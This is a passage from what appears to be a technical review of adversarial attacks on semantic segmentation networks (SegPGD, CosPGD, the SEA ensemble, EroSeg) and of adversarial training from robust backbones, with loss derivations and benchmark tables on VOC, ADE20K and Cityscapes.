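At the first step, the attack counts only correctly classified pixels. By the last step, it gives correctly and incorrectly classified pixels almost equal weight. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well because later updates can accidentally correct the misclassified pixels that the attack ignores. DAG has the same weakness because it also considers only the targets that are still classified correctly.

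Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that a pixel's weight in SegPGD jumps whenever its label changes, which can make the attack's direction fluctuate. The rising λ also gradually removes the method's advantage over PGD. CosPGD instead multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

$$w = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}$$

This weight is close to 1 when a pixel's prediction is confidently correct and falls smoothly towards 0 as the prediction becomes confidently wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a normally trained DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, on VOC with 100 steps at ε = 8. Its mIoU was 7.0 under PGD, 2.2 under SegPGD and less than 0.01 under CosPGD.

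### The losses in SEA

Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) from three other losses. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer but, unlike cross-entropy, has a maximum. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log\!\Big(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\Big)\,\big([k=y] - p_k\big)$$

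which goes to zero as p_y does. Confidently wrong pixels therefore drop out without any explicit rule.

Masked cross-entropy keeps the ordinary loss for correctly classified pixels and sets it to zero for misclassified ones. As with λ = 0 in SegPGD, some misclassified pixels may become correct again.

For the two pixels above, the table shows how fast each pixel's contribution to each loss changes as the colour value increases, with CosPGD's weights held fixed.

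| Loss | Correct pixel | Wrong pixel | Total | Attack moves the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.400 | −0.495 | −0.095 | Down |
| SegPGD, first step | +0.400 | 0 | +0.400 | Up |
| CosPGD | +0.333 | −0.005 | +0.328 | Up |
| Jensen-Shannon | +0.118 | −0.011 | +0.106 | Up |
| Masked cross-entropy | +0.400 | 0 | +0.400 | Up |

The third loss in SEA targets mIoU. An attack can't maximise the damage to mIoU one image at a time, because evaluators compute it from pixel counts over the whole test set. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. Dropping the false positives from the denominator of a class's IoU can only make the fraction larger:

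$$\mathrm{IoU}_s \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Here N_s, the true positives plus the false negatives, is the number of pixels that truly belong to class s, so the right-hand side is the accuracy on that class. Averaging over classes and separating the images i gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sum_s \frac{TP_{s,i}}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is a sum over images, so an attack can lower it image by image. Each correct pixel has weight 1/N_s. If a dataset has a million sky pixels and a thousand bird pixels, flipping one bird pixel lowers the bound as much as flipping a thousand sky pixels. The balanced loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights, using class sizes from the training set so that the attack needs no test statistics.

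The bound can be loose. If a network finds 80 of a class's 100 pixels but also wrongly assigns 80 other pixels to that class, its accuracy on the class is 80% but its IoU is only 44%.

### The shrinking budget and the worst case

SEA optimises each loss with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. In early experiments, Croce and colleagues found that the attack sometimes got stuck, whatever the loss. Larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero, so the gradients were still informative.

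The attack therefore starts with a budget larger than ε and shrinks it in stages. Of the 300 steps for each loss, the first 90 use a budget of 2ε, the next 90 use 1.5ε and the last 120 use ε. At each change, the attack clips the current perturbation to the smaller budget and continues from there. With ε = 8, the first clipping reduces a change of 15 in a colour value to 12, and the second reduces it to 8. For the same total number of steps, this schedule beat both a single run at a constant budget and three restarts in almost every case, most clearly at ε = 12.

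For pixel accuracy, SEA combines the three runs by keeping the result with the lowest accuracy for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, so SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It stops when a full round brings no improvement, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The search is fast because it only needs each image's pixel counts, but it may miss the true minimum.

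Raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 per loss lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.

### What the stronger test changed

The clearest example of a defence that failed under stronger attacks is DDC-AT, which Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021. Gu and colleagues tested it on VOC at ε = 8, using PSPNet, a segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 backbone. The model scored 28.5 mIoU under 10 steps of PGD but 10.5 under 100. Croce and colleagues reduced the mIoU to 1.3 with 300 steps of SegPGD and to 0.0 with SEA. Even at ε = 2, SegPGD left only 3.9% of pixels correct and SEA left 0.2%, compared with 92.8% on clean images.

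Agnihotri and colleagues found a separate problem in DDC-AT's released attack code. It normalized the images as if their colour values ran from 0 to 1, when they ran from 0 to 255, so the published scores under attack were wrong.

For a network that is actually robust, the strength of the test matters most at large perturbation budgets. The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU for a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained adversarially at ε = 4 from a robust backbone. The network scored 92.7% pixel accuracy and 75.9 mIoU on clean VOC images.

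| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0, 65.6 | 77.8, 47.3 | 56.6, 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7, 64.8 | 74.2, 41.4 | 45.3, 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7, 64.9 | 73.9, 41.3 | 38.6, 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2, 65.9 | 74.0, 40.6 | 31.5, 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4, 67.4 | 77.4, 38.4 | 36.9, 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6, 64.9 | 71.7, 34.6 | 28.1, 5.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 4, the one used in training, SEA and SegPGD give nearly the same accuracy. At 12, SegPGD overstates accuracy by 17 points relative to SEA, and CosPGD by 28. SEA uses three times as many steps as each single attack, but masked cross-entropy alone lowers accuracy by 14 points more than SegPGD with the same number of steps.

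The best attack loss depends on the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues suggest that at large budgets, misclassified pixels are far from the decision boundary and rarely become correct again, so masking them is safe. At small budgets, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and a loss that balances them works better.

CosPGD's poor result is partly due to how Croce and colleagues implemented it. They had no published code, and their version computes each pixel's weight with a sigmoid, which converts the class scores separately, instead of a softmax, which converts them together. If a misclassified pixel scores 3 for the correct class and 8 for another, softmax gives it a weight of about 0.007, but the sigmoid gives it 0.69, so the attack keeps targeting it.

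Agnihotri and colleagues ran both versions with APGD for 300 steps at ε = 12 on a robust UPerNet that Croce and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 47.4% under the sigmoid version and 34.6% under the softmax version, slightly below the 35.9% under SegPGD. SEA lowered it further, to 28.1%, but the softmax implementation closes much of the gap between the sigmoid version and SEA.

### Ten attacks and the problem of small objects

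In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) used a larger ensemble of ten attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four attacks came from an earlier version of SEA, and two were new attacks built on the Adam optimizer. The other four look for the smallest perturbation that ruins the output, and they clipped those perturbations to ε = 8. They tested 22 adversarially trained networks on VOC and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

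Under attack, every network trained on half clean and half attacked images classified at most 0.5% of pixels correctly. DDC-AT, one of these networks, withstood perturbations of up to about half a colour level, compared with a quarter of a level for a normally trained network. Both are too small to represent in an ordinary image file.

Networks trained only on attacked images did better, but how much better depends on the metric. Halmosi and colleagues add an image-wise mIoU, which computes the IoU within each image and then averages over images. If one image has a bird of 50,000 pixels that the network outlines perfectly, and another has a bird of 1,000 pixels that it misses, the usual class-wise IoU for birds is 98%, but the image-wise average is 50%.

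| Network on VOC, clean and attacked at ε = 8 | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 91.4, 0.0 | 67.5, 0.0 | 69.3, 0.0 |
| PSPNet, trained only on SegPGD images | 79.1, 46.2 | 23.3, 5.9 | 36.1, 13.3 |
| UPerNet of Croce and colleagues | 92.8, 71.8 | 72.1, 32.8 | 74.1, 13.2 |

The UPerNet's pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU are close to the 71.7% and 34.6 that SEA gave at this budget, although the image sizes differed. Adding more attacks therefore changed little for this network. The image-wise metric changed the assessment of its robustness, because on that metric the UPerNet does no better under attack than the much weaker PSPNet.

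Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, in which the network under attack still segments large objects but misses small ones. Their example images support this explanation because the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large one.

An average as low as 13% suggests that the attacks add patches of classes that aren't in the image, as well as making the network miss objects that are. Each added class can contribute an IoU of 0. By comparison, if an object covers 5% of an image and the network only mislabels it as background, the object's IoU is 0 and the background's is 95%, for a mean of about 48%. Image-wise mIoU is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish missing objects from false ones.

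### The background class

Evaluators often leave background pixels out of the score. Croce and colleagues object that a real attacker can't confine a perturbation's effects to the other pixels, and that a network also fails when it labels background as an object. They therefore include the background as a class in both training and testing.

Adding a background class barely reduces accuracy. On ADE20K, normally trained UPerNets with and without this class both scored 43.8 mIoU on the 150 standard classes. Counting the background in the score lowered the result to 41.1, so scores that include it are not comparable with scores that leave it out.

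On VOC, including the background can inflate pixel accuracy, because background makes up 74% of the validation pixels. A network that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% pixel accuracy, higher than the robust UPerNet's 71.8% under attack, but only about 3.5 mIoU. The attacked PSPNet's 5.9 mIoU is about 2.4 points higher than that. On object pixels alone, the PSPNet's accuracy under attack was 9.1%, while the UPerNet's was 53.0%. Reporting results both with and without background pixels keeps readers from being misled by either number.

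### Benchmarks and attacks from 2025 and 2026

The segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 models and measures each one's lowest mIoU across 20-step PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8, almost all fail completely, so the test can't rank them. Under ℓ2 attacks, models with higher clean mIoU tend to be more robust, and large versions of two newer designs, SegFormer and InternImage, keep some of their performance.

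Twenty attack steps are enough to show that an ordinary network is vulnerable, but too few to show that a defence works. DDC-AT's performance, for example, was lower under 100 steps of PGD than under 10. For a network trained to resist attacks, SEA's 900 steps per image are a better minimum.

Newer attacks also differ in which pixels they target. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, argue that existing attacks ignore how the parts of a scene relate to one another. Their attack, EroSeg, uses the network's confidence to select sensitive pixels and then spreads the perturbation to pixels with higher confidence. They report that it is more effective than existing methods.

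### No black-box attack in SEA

All of SEA's attacks need useful gradients. If a defence hides its gradients without becoming robust (gradient masking), SEA could overestimate its robustness. AutoAttack guards against this in classifiers with a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and colleagues left an equivalent for segmentation to future work. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) notes that attempts to adapt such methods to segmentation have faced serious difficulties, partly because the output has so many dimensions.

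Gradient masking is usually not a concern for adversarially trained networks, but Croce and colleagues checked for it in one of theirs using perturbations transferred from other networks. They tested a robust Segmenter, a transformer-based segmentation network, with 69.1% clean accuracy on ADE20K. At ε = 8, perturbations computed on a normally trained Segmenter reduced its accuracy to 68.6%, and perturbations computed on a Segmenter adversarially trained from an ordinary backbone reduced it to 63.1%. SEA, applied directly, reduced it to 33.3%. The direct attack did far more damage, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But this check is weaker than a real black-box search, since perturbations can fail to transfer because the two networks differ.

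## Training a robust segmentation network from a robust backbone

After the same amount of adversarial training, a segmentation network that started from a robust backbone is more accurate and more robust than one that started from an ordinary backbone. When training was short and used a two-step attack, only networks that started from a robust backbone became usefully robust. On PASCAL VOC, however, a network that started from an ordinary backbone reached nearly the same scores after six times as many epochs, which did not happen with detectors.

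### The PIR-AT procedure

Croce and colleagues call their method PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models adversarial training). It differs from ordinary adversarial training only in the backbone's starting weights:

1. Load a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4.
2. Attach a decoder with random weights.
3. Attack every image in the batch with two or five steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss over all pixels, including background. The budget is ε = 4 and the step size is about 2.5.
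4. Update the backbone and the decoder together to lower the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images.

Croce and colleagues train UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone using AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, which rises during the first epochs and then falls steadily. Training lasts 50 epochs on VOC (8,498 training images) and 128 on ADE20K. The images are random crops of about 500 by 500 pixels, some flipped or blurred. They leave out the heavier augmentation that developers normally use with this network.

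Croce and colleagues also used the same learning rate for UPerNet's backbone and decoder. UPerNet kept a clear advantage without the lower backbone rate that Faster R-CNN needed with AdamW, but it might have done better with one. Only PSPNet, which they trained with SGD, had a backbone rate ten times lower than the decoder's.

### Why training uses plain cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking a segmentation network because pixels the network already misclassifies dominate the gradient. Croce and colleagues tried adversarial training with the losses from SEA, the stronger attack they use for evaluation, but found no improvement over cross-entropy.

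Their explanation is that an attacker can ignore a pixel that is already misclassified, but training still has to correct it. For a pixel whose correct-class probability is 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient on the correct class's score is about 2.5 times as large as for a pixel at 0.6, while the Jensen-Shannon gradient is only a fifth as large. Masked cross-entropy would give the 0.01 pixel no gradient.

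This explains why these losses are bad for updating the weights. They might still work for creating the attacked images, with cross-entropy used to update the weights. This may have little effect at ε = 4 on VOC, where even SEA leaves 89% of a robust UPerNet's pixels correct. With so few wrong pixels, less of the gradient in a plain cross-entropy attack comes from pixels that are already misclassified.

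### What the robust start adds

The table gives mIoU under SEA after five-step training, for 50 epochs on VOC and 128 on ADE20K.

| Network | Ordinary start: clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Robust start: clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, VOC | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S, VOC | 74.6 | 61.6 | 30.5 | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
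| Segmenter, ViT-S, ADE20K | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 |

Starting from a robust backbone gave better results in every comparison, with a gain of 3.8 to 5.9 points at ε = 4. The benefit is not specific to convolutional networks, since it also appeared with Segmenter, a transformer with less than half as many parameters as the smaller UPerNet.

Part of the gain in mIoU at ε = 4 comes from higher clean mIoU. On VOC, the ConvNeXt-T network kept 81% of its clean mIoU at ε = 4 when it started from an ordinary backbone and 86% when it started from a robust one. If the share had stayed at 81%, the higher clean mIoU would have produced a gain of only 1.7 points instead of 5.9. By the same calculation, higher clean mIoU accounts for 2.7 of the 4.4 points gained for UPerNet on ADE20K and 0.8 of the 3.8 points for Segmenter.

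Robustness lowers clean accuracy much more on ADE20K than on VOC. A normally trained UPerNet scores 77.2 on VOC and 41.1 on ADE20K. The robust UPerNet, even when initialized from a robust backbone, scores 2 points lower on VOC and more than 9 points lower on ADE20K.

A larger backbone helps, but by less when it is robust. On VOC at ε = 4, moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S added 2.6 points when training started from an ordinary backbone and 1.1 points when it started from a robust one. The robust ConvNeXt-S had only 50 epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet, with two attack steps, so a backbone that takes fairly little compute to train can be good enough.

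No controlled comparison isolates the effect of a robust backbone on PSPNet. With a robust ResNet-50, PSPNet scored 68.9 on clean VOC images, 47.7 at ε = 4 and 11.2 at ε = 8. Croce and colleagues compared this with DDC-AT, which started from an ordinary backbone and failed completely under SEA. But DDC-AT trained on half clean and half attacked images with three attack steps, while their network trained only on attacked images with five, so the difference can't be attributed to the backbone alone.

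### How steps and epochs set the cost

The table gives the estimated training compute for each UPerNet run with ConvNeXt-T, counting an epoch with a k-step attack as k + 1 normal epochs. It leaves out the compute for the ImageNet stage, which the developer avoids only by downloading the backbone.

| Dataset and start | Steps | Epochs | Cost in normal epochs | Clean mIoU | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
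| VOC, ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| VOC, robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| VOC, ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| VOC, ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| VOC, robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| VOC, ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |
| ADE20K, ordinary | 2 | 128 | 384 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADE20K, robust | 2 | 128 | 384 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 |
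| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| ADE20K, ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |

Two-step training from an ordinary backbone failed to produce a robust segmentation network. On VOC, the network's clean mIoU was as high as after normal training, but it had almost no robustness. The ADE20K network was just as fragile, with an mIoU of 5.1 at ε = 0.5 and 0.0 at ε = 1. Croce and colleagues point out that 50 epochs of two-step training are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust.

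The two-step attack can be strong enough for training, since it worked on VOC after 300 epochs, and after only 50 when training started from a robust backbone. The network may first learn to resist the coarse training attack without becoming robust to finer ones, a failure known from single-step training. Scores under the two-step attack would help test this idea, but Croce and colleagues do not report any.

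A developer with a robust backbone can choose the number of attack steps for training based on the perturbation budget the network will face. On VOC, going from two steps to five doubles the computation and adds 4 points at ε = 4, but nearly 14 at ε = 8. Two-step training gives slightly higher clean accuracy.

On ADE20K, training for 128 epochs instead of 32 from a robust initialization raised clean mIoU by 6.5 points and mIoU at ε = 4 by 3.5 points, but lowered pixel accuracy at ε = 4 from 56.2% to 55.5%. Since mIoU weights every class equally, the extra epochs probably helped mainly with the rarer classes. Segmenter's mIoU under attack rose only from 14.2 to 14.9 with the extra epochs.

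At ε = 4, even short training runs from a robust backbone reached higher robust mIoU than long runs from an ordinary one, using a quarter of the compute. The scores were 13.7 against 12.8 for UPerNet and 14.2 against 11.1 for Segmenter. Clean mIoU was just under a point lower in the short runs.

### When an ordinary backbone catches up

On VOC with five attack steps, training for 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone gave 64.8 mIoU at ε = 4, and training for 50 epochs from a robust one gave 64.9. The ordinary backbone was slightly ahead at ε = 8. The robust backbone was somewhat ahead at ε = 12, with 28.1% pixel accuracy compared with 23.7%. By these scores, starting from a robust backbone cut the number of epochs by five-sixths but did not raise the robustness a network can reach.

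Showing that both networks reach the same maximum robustness would require training each for 300 epochs. Croce and colleagues mention a network initialized from a robust backbone and trained for that long, and call it their most robust, but they show only example images from it.

Detectors behaved differently. Even with ten times as much training, those starting from an ordinary backbone remained well below those starting from a robust one. When Li and colleagues doubled the training of their robust-start Faster R-CNN, its AP50 under A_cls fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.2. Performance seems to have plateaued with both backbones, leaving a wide gap between them.

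The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and no published study separates their effects. One difference is that a VOC crop has a label for every pixel, while a detection image has only a few boxes. This denser supervision could partly replace what the backbone would have learned in adversarial training on ImageNet. But ADE20K also has dense labels, and there the network that started from an ordinary backbone did not catch up. The 128 epochs on ADE20K process about 2.6 million images, counting repeats, the same as 300 epochs on VOC. ADE20K may need longer training because it has 150 object and scene classes.

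The difference in training attacks is another possible explanation. The segmentation networks were trained with full PGD at ε = 4, while the VOC detectors were trained at ε = 8 with the less exact attacks of free adversarial training. Ten-step PGD hardly improved the detector initialized from a robust backbone. Training from an ordinary backbone could be more sensitive to the quality of the attack, as the segmentation failures with two-step attacks suggest, but Li and colleagues report no long PGD run from an ordinary backbone.

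The backbones also differ: the segmentation result uses ConvNeXt-T and the detector result uses ResNet-50. A newer design might become robust more easily without help from ImageNet. A simple test would be to train PSPNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on attacked images only.

UPerNet's 50-epoch score may understate how much a robust backbone helps segmentation, because the full learning rate may have overwritten some of the backbone's robust features, as it apparently did in Faster R-CNN. A run with a lower learning rate for the backbone would show whether this happened.

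### Later tests of the released networks

Croce and colleagues released their code and robust models, and at least two other groups have attacked the models. Agnihotri and colleagues used one of them, a UPerNet, to compare versions of CosPGD. Halmosi and colleagues tested two, with ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S backbones, against their ensemble of ten attacks. They call these two networks SEA-AT, although the training used PGD, not SEA.

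Compared with normal training, robust training lowered clean mIoU from 72.5 to 72.1 with ConvNeXt-T and from 75.4 to 73.5 with ConvNeXt-S. These small drops support the claim that PIR-AT reduces clean accuracy only slightly on VOC.

However, the larger backbone, ConvNeXt-S, lost its advantage under the ten attacks. At ε = 8, it had led by 1.8 points of mIoU under SEA, but under the ten attacks the two networks scored 32.7 and 32.8.

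Neither group trained new networks with PIR-AT, so these tests confirm that the released models are robust by the usual metrics but do not replicate the comparison between starting from a robust backbone and starting from an ordinary one.

### Training on stronger attacks from an ordinary backbone

Other work on robust segmentation has tried to improve the training attack instead of the backbone. Gu and colleagues split each batch in half, attack one half with SegPGD, and update the weights on the sum of the clean and attacked losses. They train PSPNet and DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, which Croce and colleagues list as ordinary. The attack budget is 8. The table gives PSPNet's mIoU on VOC under 100-step attacks.

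| Training attack | Under PGD | Under SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 19.2 | 17.0 |

Under the stronger test, replacing PGD with SegPGD added less than a point, while increasing the number of steps from three to seven added more than six. The SegPGD-trained network's score of 17.0 is higher than the 11.2 of the PSPNet trained with PIR-AT, but the comparison is unfair because the SegPGD network was trained with a budget of 8 instead of 4, which helps at ε = 8, and was tested with a much weaker attack than SEA. Nobody has tested it with SEA because Gu and colleagues did not release it.

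Halmosi and colleagues retrained the method. The models they trained with half the images left clean failed as completely as DDC-AT, but when they attacked every training image, the choice of training attack began to matter. On Cityscapes, PSPNet scored 20.3 mIoU after SegPGD training and 16.4 after PGD training, and DeepLabV3 scored 20.7 and 15.7. On VOC, the difference was only about half a point.

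A better attack can therefore help training in some settings, even though Croce and colleagues saw no benefit from the SEA losses. One possible reason for the difference is that these Cityscapes networks were trained at ε = 8, where more pixels are already misclassified during each attack and plain PGD wastes more of each step on them.

Training only on attacked images greatly reduced performance on clean images when the network started from an ordinary backbone. On VOC, the SegPGD-trained PSPNet scored 23.3 on clean images and 5.9 under attack. The PIR-AT network, with the same architecture and a robust ResNet-50, scored 68.9 and 11.2. This comparison only hints at how much the backbone matters for PSPNet, because the training budgets, steps, learning rates and test attacks all differ.

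EroSeg-AT, which Song and colleagues published in January 2026, continues this line of work. Its attack starts with correctly classified pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8, on the assumption that these are the easiest to change. At step t, the threshold rises to

$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\, e^{-0.8t}$$

so it reaches 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. The attack also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

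Song and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 backbones at ε = 8. They do not mention robust pretraining. The table shows mIoU on VOC after training with seven-step attacks.

| Training attack | PSPNet: clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | DeepLabV3: clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.2 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| SegPGD | 57.5 | 27.7 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
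| EroSeg | 63.3 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

EroSeg-AT gave the best scores on both clean and attacked images. But the strongest attack tested was 20-step PGD, and going from 10 to 20 steps cut the scores by about a third. The attack was still far from converged, so the true robustness could be much lower. EroSeg-AT also includes clean images in its training loss, as did the half-clean methods that collapsed under stronger attacks. It needs to be tested with SEA before it can be compared with PIR-AT.

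The results also cast doubt on SegPGD training. Networks trained with SegPGD scored lower under 20-step PGD than those trained with plain PGD in seven of eight comparisons, although this test attack favours PGD-trained networks.

None of these studies combines a specialized training attack with a robust backbone, although the two are compatible. SegPGD would add almost no computation to PIR-AT because it only reweights the pixels.

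### Panoptic segmentation

Panoptic segmentation combines detection with semantic segmentation. The network assigns a class to every pixel and also separates individual objects, so that two overlapping cars become two segments. The usual metric is panoptic quality (PQ). For each class, evaluators match predicted segments to true ones with an IoU above 0.5 and compute

$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}} \mathrm{IoU}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

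where TP counts matched pairs, FP unmatched predictions and FN missed segments. The final score is the average over classes.

Li and colleagues applied their detector recipe to PanopticFPN, a network with a feature pyramid, starting from a robust ResNet-50. On COCO at ε = 4, the network scored 20.6 PQ under A_cls. The previous best result, by Daza and colleagues, was 15.9 PQ for the same kind of network.

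The comparison favours the older network because it was tested with a weaker attack. On a normally trained PanopticFPN, the attack by Daza and colleagues left a PQ of 12.3, while A_cls left 1.5. Li and colleagues could not run A_cls on the older robust network because its weights were not public, so the true gap may be larger than 4.7 points.

Nearly all the improvement came from finding more segments correctly. The metric's recognition component rose from 20.0 to 26.1, while the average overlap of matched segments barely changed, from 72.0 to 72.6. This fits the pattern in detectors, where A_cls mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background.

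Li and colleagues did not train a PanopticFPN from an ordinary backbone with the same recipe, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the backbone. They describe the experiment as preliminary.
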